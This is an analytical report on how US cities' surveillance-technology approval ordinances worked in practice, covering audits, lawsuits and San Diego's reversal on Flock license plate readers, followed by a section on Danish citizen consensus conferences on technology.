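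The auditors also found that nobody was responsible for checking whether departments obeyed the law. The committee could guide departments but had no authority to monitor them. When a department used a technology in an emergency without approval, the supervisors learned of it only if the department told them. The police had posted six reports of such uses, one 8 days late and another 45 days late. No other department had posted any, and the auditors did not establish whether others had used the emergency exception. Departments also investigated complaints against themselves and reported their own corrective measures.

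All 12 annual reports in the sample arrived on time, but some contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the Fire Department stated only that it had used the technology "according to policy". San Francisco's police reported the number of ShotSpotter alerts but did not analyse how many were real gunshots. San Jose published that analysis for its own gunshot detectors. Of 270 alerts between late February and the end of 2023, 172 (64%) were correct and 51 were false. False alerts fell from 42 before 8 July to 9 afterwards. A council could use figures like these to decide whether to renew a contract. Without them, San Francisco's supervisors would have had to trust that the system was accurate.

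Some of the violations the auditors found were trivial. Most departments in the first sample had missed at least one step of the approval procedure, such as posting draft policies on their own websites. The auditors thought this did little harm, because the supervisors' ordinary legislative process already made the drafts public.

### San Jose's risk tiers

The auditors objected to the uniform approval process, under which a device that anonymously counts people entering a park gets the same review as a drone capable of face recognition. They recommended amending the law so that riskier technologies get more scrutiny, and offered San Jose as a model.

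San Jose's Digital Privacy Office rates each proposed use by its likely effect on people, the sensitivity of the data, and whether people know about the collection or consent to it. The rating, which determines the next step, would be low for counting cars to make a junction safer and high for identifying people to punish them.

| Risk | What the process requires | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The initial risk assessment only | Privacy office |
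| Medium | A written plan for using the data, posted for public comment | Privacy office |
| High | A plan and public comment, plus in-person outreach and a published privacy review | Privacy office, after the city manager's office and the council have reviewed it |

The office also does some checking after approval. For the 2023 reports on gunshot detection and license plate readers, its staff reviewed access logs to verify that police had complied with their plans. The office had four full-time employees and one part-time employee. San Francisco had assigned one full-time employee to administer its ordinance, with no additional funding.

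One weakness of a tiered system is that staff decide the tier, so if an official rates a risky use as medium, the council never sees it. The auditors relied on San Jose's handbook, published reports and staff interviews, and did not test for themselves whether police there obeyed the rules.

San Francisco's supervisors rejected the recommendation. They replied that the technology committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice. They also said that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, which is hard to reconcile with the first point. The City Administrator accepted the auditors' other five recommendations. In September 2025 the Administrator's office gave the committee authority to issue standards for departments and promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee had enough resources.

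### How cities narrowed the laws

Over the same period, San Francisco exempted more police technology from the law. In January 2022, Mayor London Breed proposed a ballot measure with broad exceptions for the police, then withdrew it two months later after public opposition, according to the ACLU of Northern California, which had organised much of that opposition. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which allowed police to try a new technology for a year before submitting a policy. It also ended the approval requirement for body-worn cameras, public safety cameras, and drones used in vehicle chases, including drones that use face recognition.

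The district attorney and the sheriff could already claim exemptions by letter, because California bars cities from obstructing their investigations and prosecutions. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, including face recognition software at both. As a result, a GPS tracker needs an approved policy if a probation officer uses it, but not if a sheriff's deputy does. The two offices argued that publishing the details would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors suggested keeping sensitive details confidential but still requiring policies and monitoring, which would address most of that concern.

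Proposition E is awkward for supporters of public approval because voters took away part of the supervisors' control over the police. That vote was a more direct form of democracy than the process that had given the supervisors this control. Anyone who defends the approval laws by saying that the public should decide has to accept that the public may choose less oversight.

In San Diego the council made the changes itself. By July 2023, city staff had identified more than 300 surveillance technologies already in use, and none had completed the review. The grace period was about to end. Unlike San Francisco's deadline, San Diego's carried a serious penalty, because the city would probably have had to pause unreviewed tools that staff relied on every day. To avoid that, the council voted unanimously to extend the period by three years (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance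 technology review by three years*).

The council also exempted databases used for internal administration, such as software for tracking job applicants, which removed some low-risk work. The exemptions it approved in January 2024 mattered more because they covered police records systems and ARJIS, a set of law-enforcement databases. EFF opposed the changes, arguing that these databases needed security audits and limits on sharing with federal agencies. It also reported that police unions had pressed the city to halt some provisions on the misuse of surveillance, in case they conflicted with union contracts.

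Exigent-circumstances exceptions also weaken approval, by changing who decides or when. In Detroit, the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, approves certain emergency uses instead of the council, as Judge Brock Swartzle (2025) noted in *Eagan v City of Detroit*. Tawana Petty objected to the ordinance because police would define the emergency. If so, the commissioners can check only the cases that police choose to bring them. In San Francisco, at least, the exception doesn't look like the main way around the law. Police there posted six reports of emergency use but openly used 22 technologies without a policy.

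### What the lawsuits achieved

*Eagan* was about ShotSpotter. Detroit police had used the system since 2020, before the city's ordinance took effect, and in 2022 they asked the council to extend the contract and to pay for sensors in new areas. The ordinance requires an impact report to be on the city's website at least 14 days before any hearing on a purchase. The council's public safety committee had the requests on its agenda in June, July and September, before any report was online. The report appeared on 28 September, one day after the council had approved the extension and 13 days before it approved the expansion.

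Residents and a local nonprofit sued. The city argued that the ordinance didn't apply to technology it already had, and that in any case it had substantially complied. Its lawyer also argued that the council could have shown "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approved the contracts, BridgeDetroit reported. The trial judge rejected the idea that officials could choose whether to follow their own rules, but found that the city had posted the report in time.

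In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the finding on timing, with one judge dissenting. Swartzle, writing for the majority, held that buying a technology before the ordinance existed did not count as approval under it, so both contracts had to go through the full procedure. The city had repeatedly broken the posting rule. The residents lost on their other complaint, that the report was too thin, because police had provided information under every required heading and the residents could not point to a standard in the ordinance for how good the answers had to be.

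The residents had proved a violation, but the court was unsure whether the ordinance offered any remedy. The majority was reluctant to void the contracts, partly because police had held many meetings with residents before the votes, and it sent the question of a remedy back to the trial court. The city's chief lawyer said the ruling did not stop the use of ShotSpotter. John Philo, a lawyer who supported the residents' case, complained of a double standard, because a contract can be nullified when a city breaks its purchasing rules, according to BridgeDetroit (2025).

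By the time of the ruling, the expansion contract had less than nine months left. On the day it expired, 30 June 2026, the council voted 5–4 to extend ShotSpotter for another nine months at a cost of about $2.1 million, as Dailey (2026) reports in *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*. The lawsuit did not remove any sensors, but it set a precedent that should make it harder for Detroit to skip the notice period again.

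Other suits have also had limited effects. San Francisco police watched the 2020 protests live through hundreds of private cameras without the supervisors' approval. EFF discovered this two months later through a records request and, with the ACLU, sued on behalf of three activists. In 2022, while the case was on appeal, the supervisors voted 7–4 for a policy that allowed such live viewing, giving police permission to do much of what the activists were suing over. ACLU of Northern California nevertheless credits the review process with turning the permanent programme police had proposed into a 15-month pilot with an independent audit. Secure Justice sued San Francisco in July 2024 over its missing use policies, and the city still had a backlog almost two years later.

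The longest dispute was in Oakland. Brian Hofer, who chaired the privacy board and ran Secure Justice, had been asking the police since 2019 for audits of their license plate readers. The Oaklandside, a local news site, reports that the department told Hofer to file a public records request like anyone else, and then did not hand over everything. In February 2021 the board recommended suspending the readers, but a council committee instead ordered the police to produce the records. In August the police admitted they had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They were also keeping scans for two years, although their policy said six months, and had given the FBI access that the policy didn't allow.

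Hofer and Secure Justice sued that September, using the clause that lets anyone enforce the ordinance. They asked the court to order the release of the records and the destruction of scans more than six months old. In October 2022 a council member brokered an agreement on plate readers between the police chief and Hofer, according to the City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement Between OPD and Privacy Commission* (2022). The council let the police keep using the readers. A 2024 settlement apparently resolved the same lawsuit. *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data with feds* reports Hofer's claim that police then breached the settlement.

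Secure Justice sued again in November 2025, this time asking the court to prohibit Oakland from using its plate readers at all, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). The dispute was over whether the police had kept promises won through four years of litigation and negotiation. In December, the council approved a new two-year contract for 290 cameras, Local News Matters reported.

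Oakland's board has had some successes without going to court. Police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate people's phones, since 2006. They first described the devices in public in 2016, at one of the board's early meetings. The board then drafted a policy requiring a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. But the board's members were volunteers with no lawyer or investigator of their own. Reem Suleiman, a board member, said they had no time to track down facts the police left out. Hofer doubted the model could work without an inspector general, an independent official with staff who can examine a department's records.

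### New York's inspector general

New York has such an official, although its council has no vote on police technology. The inspector general for the police published a first report on the city's surveillance law in 2022. One of its 15 recommendations was that police publish a separate policy for each technology. City & State New York (2024) reported that the department rejected many of the recommendations and said its new tools were only "enhancements" of technologies that already had policies.

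The inspector's next report, in May 2024, examined five tools that police had introduced in 2023 without writing a new policy for any of them. The inspector agreed that four were enhancements or new uses of existing technology, including a GPS tracker and a patrol robot, but found that the additions to the old policies left out required information. The fifth, a remotely operated robot called Digidog, needed its own policy. A December 2024 report on drones found that the department had not disclosed everything its drones could do.

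Police could ignore the recommendations, and at first they often did. In May 2025 the council amended the law to require policies for all new and distinct technologies, and in February 2026 the department updated every policy it had. Its compliance then improved sharply. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police Department Issues Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) lists 18 of the 32 recommendations in the three reports as fully implemented, including several that police had earlier rejected. The inspector attributes much of the change to the amended law, so the reports seem to have worked best after the council made some of their recommendations legally binding.

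Most of the improvement was in what police disclose. The department still rejects recommendations to build in ways of tracking whether officers use each technology as its policy describes and to give the inspector the data-access and retention terms in its vendor contracts. It accepted the periodic audits of face recognition searches that the amended law requires, but had not fully put them in place. New Yorkers can now read more accurate rules, but they still have little independent evidence about whether officers follow them.

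### The agencies' reply

Officials in several cities say the laws required more than their staff could do. Joe DeVries, Oakland's chief privacy officer, called compliance "a heavy lift" and attributed the missing records to misunderstandings rather than obstruction, The Oaklandside reported. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its ordinance, and its chief privacy officer still called the work a slog. In San Diego, Chloe Madison, an adviser to the mayor, calculated that a meeting on each of 300 technologies in each of nine council districts would mean 2,700 community meetings a year.

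Madison's figure assumes a separate meeting for every technology in every district. If staff presented ten technologies at a time, the number would fall to 270. Several council members supported combining them, particularly because few residents were attending some of the meetings. The police later chose to hold one central meeting instead of one per district. Much of the original burden came from a rule that the city could loosen without exempting any technology.

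The San Francisco audit supports part of the complaint. It describes the law as burdensome, and one employee could not draft dozens of policies and guide them through approval in six months. But a shortage of central staff doesn't explain why the police were so far behind everyone else. By March 2026 the police had three technologies approved and 26 older ones waiting, while all other departments together had 90 approved and 11 waiting. Some gap is expected, because police technology is more sensitive and probably takes longer to review, and many of the other approvals were for social-media tools. But the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

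The audit also weakens the case for how San Francisco responded to the burden of reviews. If officials had too much to review, they could have stopped reviewing people counters. Proposition E instead exempted cameras and pursuit drones, which pose much greater risks to privacy, and still required review of people counters.

The public-safety argument is harder to assess, because the auditors did not measure effects on crime and the departments' own reports often contained too little detail to help. In Detroit, assistant police chief Franklin Hayes told the council that officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert had found a gunshot victim alive when nobody had called 911. Dailey reports vendor figures showing that police responded to 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025. They recovered shell casings in just over 12% of cases and found witnesses in just over 2%. First responders gave aid to a victim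 in under 1%, which could still mean more than 200 people. The figures don't show how many of those people would have received help anyway because someone had also called 911.

Even if ShotSpotter saves lives, that doesn't justify skipping the procedure, though it is a reason for the council to approve it. San Francisco's police never had to switch off their older equipment while the policies for it were overdue, and the law let them use new tools in an emergency. Detroit's police could have met their deadline by posting a report two weeks before the first hearing.

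## Why did cities approve license plate readers and later remove them?

San Diego is the clearest case of a council using an approval ordinance to end the use of a technology it had approved. The council authorised license plate readers on 500 streetlights in August 2023, renewed them in December 2025 and ended them in November 2026. It reversed itself because three members who had supported renewal changed their minds. One cited federal immigration enforcement. The other two reacted to searches that police had run four months before the renewal vote but that became public only eleven months after it.

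### From traffic sensors to plate readers

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on its first streetlights with cameras and sensors, which its Sustainability Department wanted for tracking traffic and available parking. The police took well over a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group opposed to the cameras. In 2018 the police began using the footage in investigations, including one into a deadly shooting at a restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and the video later helped convict the deputy.

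The police did not have to buy anything because the cameras were already up. Once police use of the cameras became known, privacy and civil-rights groups and technology experts together opposed it, and the city switched off the whole network in late summer 2020. The 2022 approval ordinance covers new uses of old equipment as well as purchases.

The San Diego police soon asked for streetlight cameras again, this time with plate readers attached. In June 2023 the privacy board advised the council to refuse. One of its members, Paul Khalid Alexander, told councillors they did not know enough to vote yes. In August the council approved the cameras 7–2 and the readers 6–3, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*. Vivian Moreno, who voted for the cameras but against the readers, worried that immigration authorities could get the data.

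The majority argued that the city had followed its new ordinance and that the ordinance was working as intended. The review was supposed to check the police, but it also gave councillors a reason to approve what the police wanted. They could point to a published policy and a 30-day limit on keeping plate data, neither of which would have helped much in defending the earlier network. Opponents still had questions about how the city would store the data and who else would see it, but nobody could test the answers because the new network did not exist yet.

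The cameras and readers were the first technologies to get through the ordinance's process, according to the San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023). In November 2023, the council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras and paired them with Flock Safety's readers, ABC 10 News reported in *San Diego Mayor Gloria signs use of Smart Streetlights, license plate readers*.

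The sharing problem appeared within weeks. Tamrat, a writer for the San Diego newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, reported that outside agencies searched the city's plate data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. Mayor Todd Gloria said a configuration error had let in law enforcement agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a digest of press reports, names Border Patrol and ICE among the searchers. A guest speaker later warned that Flock's system shares data unless users restrict access, according to minutes from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). If so, the limits the council had approved depended on someone changing the default setting.

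### Why the council renewed the readers

In its annual advice on the readers, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (November 2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board found that both Flock and the police were breaking the ordinance. It advised the council to stop using the readers until the police had fixed the problems. The board seems to have hardened its position late on, since what appears to be its earlier draft recommended approval on condition that the police made changes.

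Much of the board's concern was that the city had no practical way to check whether anyone outside the police department had accessed the plate data. Flock stored the data on Amazon's servers, and its access logs probably covered only the department's own part of the system. The board therefore wanted Flock to sign a statement, at least once a year, that it had obeyed the use policy, had shared nothing beyond what the police had reported, and had suffered no breach. A signed statement is fairly weak protection because it comes from the company under suspicion, but the board apparently thought it was the best available. The board also noticed that nobody at the city seemed to be reading Flock's security audits, and that the one Flock had provided did not assess privacy.

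A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted 4–0 to renew all 54 police technologies, according to *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (Bremer, 2025). The full council met on 9 December and, after nearly six hours of comment and debate, renewed 52 of the policies unanimously, the streetlight cameras 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3. Hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the readers, according to *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, a report by the local public broadcaster KPBS.

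Councillors knew about the unauthorised searches when they voted. Police chief Scott Wahl called the lapse "an honest miss", and Gloria said the city had shut off the feature responsible and now audited the system weekly. Councilman Raul Campillo argued that San Diego had one of the strongest use policies for this technology. His claim was fair at least on retention, since the city kept plate data for 30 days, while the county sheriff could keep it for a year and Escondido police for two.

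Figueroa reported that Councilmember Marni von Wilpert would not give up a useful tool over the "theoretical possibility" that the federal government could get the data. But in October, California's attorney general had sued neighbouring El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

The police credited the readers with helping in about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests, and pointed to a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. These figures don't show how many of the arrests the police would have made without the readers, and thefts could have fallen for other reasons. The privacy board had asked for context for figures like these. For example, the police had reported that the readers helped in 11 homicide investigations, and the board wanted to know how many homicides the city had in a year.

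The council agreed to reconsider the readers' funding, about $2 million a year, based on the annual review, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations.

### What changed in eleven months

In April 2026, the board accepted the police department's other 53 technologies but unanimously rejected the readers until the police had fully addressed its recommendations, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). Members also asked about press reports of a deal for another product, Flock Nova. The city attorney said it was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for the board to review.

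None of this persuaded the council at first. In June it passed a budget that kept the readers running, according to *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations* (Gotta, 2026).

Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, was the first to change sides. On 13 October, he called for their removal because they were causing too much fear in local communities (Murray, 2026, *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support*). He said ICE's expanded operations at local schools and construction sites had changed his mind (KOGO News, 2026, *Councilmember Calls For Immediate Removal Of Flock Cameras*). In his reported remarks, he cited residents' fear that ICE was using the cameras but offered no new evidence that it was.

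A month later, on 12 November, McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* that police officials had used Flock in internal affairs searches to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. The officer was the one under investigation, although some coverage suggested that a rogue officer had used the cameras to follow a victim.

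The Dispute Index reports that the officer met the woman on a domestic violence call and allegedly began sleeping with her. In August 2025, investigators ordered a search of the plate data to see whether the pair's own cars had been close together, and found no sign of this. Location data from his patrol car, not the plate readers, later placed that car at her home.

The police say their policy allowed the searches. They told reporters that internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations, each into a specific allegation of misconduct, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Exploiting a victim is serious misconduct, and the policy's phrase "official law enforcement purposes" is broad enough to cover investigating an officer for it. But the woman was a crime victim, and the police had promoted the readers mainly as a way to solve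 crimes and find missing people. The police union's president had said in 2023 that voting against the readers would embolden criminals, but the union now demanded that the city stop using Flock for non-criminal investigations of staff.

Campillo and von Wilpert both withdrew their support after the story. Campillo had argued in December that a strict policy kept the data from being misused, and the disclosure undercut that argument. He said the searches called "the entire program into question" and demanded an immediate suspension and an audit.

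The timing helps to separate the effects of these events. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that Whitburn's announcement had already given opponents a majority. But the mayor could veto a decision to stop using the readers, and *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026) noted that overriding a veto takes six of the council's nine votes. In October, Gloria was still saying that limits on the readers would make life easier for criminals. Campillo's reversal gave opponents their sixth vote on 12 November, and Gloria promised the next day not to use his veto, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (PANA, 2026), a reposted KPBS report. So immigration enforcement produced the majority, and the news about the searches protected it from a veto. Gloria might have given way without that news, but nothing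 he said in October suggested he would.

Other explanations are more speculative. The unauthorised searches of 2023–24 can't explain the change by themselves, because the council knew about them when it renewed the readers, but they may have made some members less willing to forgive the next failure.

The effect of campaigning is hard to assess. The TRUST SD Coalition, an alliance of about 60 nonprofits, had fought the readers from the start, and the local ACLU foundation sued the city over them in September 2026. But opponents had also packed the December 2025 hearing, and they lost. Perhaps their main achievement was keeping the question open until events changed the votes. Developments outside the city also helped them. KPBS counted 20 places across the country that voted in 2025 to disable, reject or terminate Flock technology, and the Policing Project's *Q&A with Culver City Mayor Freddy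 Puza on Regulating ALPRs* attributes an unprecedented number of new local restrictions to federal immigration enforcement.

Money may have mattered a little. When Gloria gave up his veto, he said that every city investment had to justify itself, and the June budget had left some libraries and recreation centres without full funding. But the council had accepted the same cost for the readers in that budget. The national election was on 3 November, 13 days before the council voted. The decisive votes came from three sitting members who changed position, and none of them gave an electoral reason in the statements that the press reported.

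### What the annual review added

On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of the readers. It voted separately, 5–2, to end the use of the streetlight cameras, and it kept dozens of other police technologies. Formally, the council used the annual review to withdraw the authorisation it had given under the ordinance, though most headlines described this as ending the Flock contract. Council President Joe LaCava had moved the item up from December because of the internal affairs story.

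The review guaranteed opponents a vote before the end of the year, but they probably could have got one without it. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that on 21 October the council's budget committee had unanimously advanced a proposal to cancel the contract. The city had also switched off its first camera network in 2020, before the ordinance existed. A scheduled review makes it easier for a majority to act, but it doesn't create one. The same annual review had ended in renewal eleven months earlier, even though the board had advised the council against the readers.

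The ordinance may have made the removal simpler. Flock's contract was an addendum to the larger agreement with Ubicquia, so a dispute over cancelling it could have affected the rest of that agreement. Once the council withdrew its authorisation, the police had no right to use the readers, regardless of the contract's terms. Voting on each technology separately also let the council remove two systems without affecting the others.

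The review failed to uncover the searches, which investigators ran in August 2025, even though that autumn the police revised their annual report, the board examined it, a committee held a hearing and the council debated for hours. The police considered the searches permitted, so they had no reason to report them as violations. Gloria had assured residents that "every search is logged and reviewed", but a reviewer who shared the department's reading of the policy would have seen nothing wrong. The public learned of the searches from a newly released internal affairs report (Letoi, 2026, *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers*) and from the journalists who wrote about it.

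The council could have learned about the searches for internal investigations before the December 2025 renewal vote from an annual count of searches by purpose that listed them as a category. If Campillo and von Wilpert had reacted then as they did a year later, the renewal would have failed 3–5.

According to PANA, every officer except two administrators had lost access to the system by noon on the day after the vote. Police kept the plate records they had already saved as evidence, and the city was arranging to have the rest deleted. Flock confirmed on 20 November that it had disconnected its services. The cameras were still on their poles after the vote (KPBS, *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*, 2026), but Ubicquia was to remove them at no cost to the city.

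San Diego's council approved license plate readers when they were new and ended their use after officers had come to rely on them, even though taking equipment away from the police is usually harder than refusing it. The council probably changed course because it had more evidence. In 2023, opponents could only predict that outsiders would get into the data and that police would find unexpected uses for it. By the end of 2026, both had happened, and federal immigration enforcement had made the consequences of a leak look much worse.

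### Oakland's approval in the same month

Oakland's council also overrode its privacy board in December 2025. The board had voted 4–2 against a new Flock contract. A council committee then split 2–2, which could have stopped the proposal, but the full council considered it anyway. After resignations from the board, the council approved the two-year contract 7–1.

The council attached amendments on data sharing and audits. It is unclear whether the police have followed them, but the police skipped audits in earlier years, which is a reason for doubt.

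Oakland approved license plate readers by a much wider margin than San Diego. Two changed votes would have defeated the readers in San Diego, while three would only have produced a tie in Oakland. Yet Oakland had seemed better placed to refuse them, because its privacy board was older, anyone can sue to enforce its ordinance, and its council had already seen years of documented violations. Councils evidently draw different conclusions from a history of broken rules, and Oakland's chose to write more rules.

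### Removals in cities without an ordinance

Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, ended its contract with Flock over privacy objections, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Nearby San Jose kept its license plate readers, but its council voted unanimously to scale back parts of the programme after a proposal from the police chief.

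In Richmond, north of Oakland, the police chief switched off the readers in November 2025 after learning about a national search feature, Richmondside (2026) reported. He did not have to consult anyone, yet he was more cautious than the elected council, which voted 4–3 in March 2026 to turn them back on.

The table compares these decisions with those of cities that have approval ordinances. For the California cities, "no" means Secure Justice's January 2022 count of such laws did not include them. For cities in other states, it means they were not among the 14 places Fidler listed in 2020. Any city marked "no" could have passed a law since.

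| City | Approval ordinance? | Decision on plate readers, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Yes | Renewed, then ended |
| Oakland | Yes | New two-year contract |
| Berkeley | Yes | Renewed for a year, with a larger expansion refused |
| Mountain View | No | Ended |
| Albany (California), El Paso, New Bedford | No | Decided against |
| Richmond (California) | No | Switched off by the police chief, restored by the council |
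| San Jose | No, but a city privacy office reviews new uses | Kept under tighter rules |
| Cleveland | No | Decided in favour |
| Los Angeles | No | Pilot went ahead |

A city can remove plate readers without an approval ordinance, through an ordinary vote on a contract. Oakland's decision shows that having an ordinance doesn't guarantee removal. The table can't show whether ordinances make removal more likely, because it includes only cities whose decisions made the news. Removal was rare in 2025. Axios reports that more than 6,000 agencies use Flock's readers, so even if all 20 places KPBS counted had been existing customers, they would have been about 0.3% of the total.

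The number of council votes needed to stop a plate reader program depends on how the city's rules frame the question. In October 2026 a majority of the Los Angeles council opposed a pilot of plate readers made by Axon, but the 9–6 vote was one short of the ten needed to send the agreement back to the city's police commission, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). If the pilot had required the council's approval, the same split would have stopped it.

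San Diego's rules also make it easier to keep a technology than to get it approved. The police needed the votes of five of the nine council members to get the readers in 2023. After that, four members and a mayor willing to veto their removal could have kept them, because the other five members would have been one vote short of an override.

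## What did citizen panels on technology achieve in Europe?

American approval ordinances leave the decision to elected councils, and residents contribute mainly by speaking at a hearing. From the 1980s, several European countries instead gave small groups of ordinary citizens days to study a technology and question experts about it, but no vote on what happened next. This process is called participatory technology assessment, and it produces a judgement intended for policymakers. In its best-known form, the Danish consensus conference, the citizens write a joint report.

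The Danish parliament founded the Board of Technology in 1985 to stimulate debate, at a time when the public was worried about nuclear energy and other technologies. According to Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, the Board took its format from American medicine, where groups of experts had met since 1977 to assess medical technologies, and replaced the experts with lay people. The first conference took place in 1987. Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, lists 23 by the end of 2003, on subjects including infertility, electronic identity cards and the future of fishing. Other countries copied the model, most often for disputes over genetic engineering.

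### How a Danish conference worked

The Board chose its topics through a yearly consultation open to suggestions from public bodies, associations and individuals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could also ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so that the report would arrive in time to be useful. The Board looked for topics that were current, controversial, dependent on expert knowledge and narrow enough for a panel to handle.

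For each conference, the Board appointed a planning committee of six to eight specialists in different aspects of the subject. The committee approved the panel's introductory reading, often written by a science journalist, and drew up a list of experts who could appear. These details come from *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), a study of the Board's 2003 conference on environmental economics.

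The Board recruited the panel by inviting about 2,000 people picked at random. Those interested had to send a letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. Some 120 to 150 people usually did, and the Board chose 14 of them to give a mix of ages, occupations, education and regions, according to Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010). Panel sizes varied from 12 to 16 according to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a recent evaluation of the model, and from 10 to 25 according to Hendriks.

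The panel first met for two preparatory weekends. Its members read about the subject, got to know one another, wrote the questions they wanted answered, and picked experts from the committee's list. This choice was hard for people new to a field, so the organisers usually helped.

The conference itself lasted four days and was open to an audience. On the first day the experts answered the panel's questions. On the second day the panel and the audience questioned them further. The panel then withdrew and spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing its report. On the fourth morning the panel read the report aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. At some conferences the experts could reply, and the panel could then revise its text.

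The word "consensus" is slightly misleading, because the Danish organisers wanted to see how far the panel could agree without forcing it to. Panels in other countries have published majority and minority statements, which can be informative. At a German conference on genetic testing in 2001, all eleven women opposed testing embryos before implantation, and all but one of the men supported it. Hendriks notes that neither the expert committees nor the wider German debate had revealed this difference.

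A panel member gave up eight days over about three months. The organisers needed six to eighteen months to prepare. Hendriks puts the cost of a conference, excluding the organisers' salaries, at $70,000 to $200,000, which is at least $5,000 for each member of a 14-person panel.

The finished report went to parliament. Hendriks points out that Danish members of parliament did not have to consider it, contrary to common belief. But the Board had regular contact with members and committees, which made its reports more likely to be read than most advice from the public.

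### What members of parliament and the public made of it

The main study of the conferences' effects is Joss (1998), *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some of them in depth. In the study's representative poll of 1,000 people, 17% had heard of the conferences and could name several of their topics.

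After roughly a decade, about one Dane in six knew of the conferences. That is low for a procedure meant to stimulate national debate, but respectable for the work of a parliamentary advisory body. Press coverage was fairly good, and a single conference often produced more than a hundred clippings.

Joss concluded that some conferences had led members of parliament to draft or amend legislation, while others had little or no direct effect on policy. Joss saw panels as an aid to elected representatives' own assessment of a technology and did not claim that they could replace those representatives. Joss also thought panels would probably work better in countries with a strong and articulate civil society.

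The survey of politicians is good evidence of how members regarded the conferences, but limited evidence of the conferences' influence. Members who liked the conferences may have been more likely to return the form, and a member who already opposed something may sincerely misremember a panel's report as the reason. Finding out whether a panel changed a law requires looking at particular decisions and asking what parliament would probably have done without the panel.

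### Would parliament have decided the same anyway?

Accounts of the Danish model often cite two decisions. The first followed the Board's 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, timed to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Levidow (2009) reports in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?* that Parliament accepted one of the panel's key recommendations and excluded animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987 to 1990.

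Parliament was already inclined to be strict. In 1986 a "green" majority had passed a law that barred the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. In practice this was a ban for several years. Environmental groups, Friends of the Earth above all, had started the debate before the Board held any conference, and parliament was funding them to continue it.

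Still, the panel may well have influenced this decision. The 1986 law dealt with releases into the environment, whereas the 1987 vote was about which research the state should fund, and a majority worried about modified crops in fields did not have to single out animals in laboratories. The exclusion matched a specific recommendation that the panel made in the same season, which suggests that the panel at least helped to determine what was excluded. A draft of the research programme from before the conference would help to settle the matter. The effect was also modest, since the vote withheld public money from one kind of research for about three years but did not by itself forbid it.

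The second decision concerned food irradiation, the use of ionising radiation to kill insects and microbes and make food keep longer. After a 1989 conference on the subject, the Danish parliament rejected it for everything except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy.

Here the case for the panel is much weaker, because politicians elsewhere were reaching the same position without one. The European Commission proposed common rules on irradiation in 1988, but members of the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 263 votes to 66 in October 1989. Their amendments would have allowed irradiation only for spices, condiments and dried aromatic plants, according to the European Parliament's *Foods and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation. Framework Directive* (1989). That is almost exactly the Danish policy. The issue was also prominent in Britain, where the first briefing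 note from parliament's science office, POST, was *Irradiation of food* (1989).

A decade later, Germany and Sweden banned food irradiation while France, Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium allowed it for some foods, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, so a Danish ban was not inevitable. But when the EU eventually agreed on a law, its first list of permitted foods contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, and countries could keep their existing restrictions, according to a European Parliament summary. Denmark's parliament would probably have adopted the same policy without a panel, perhaps a little later.

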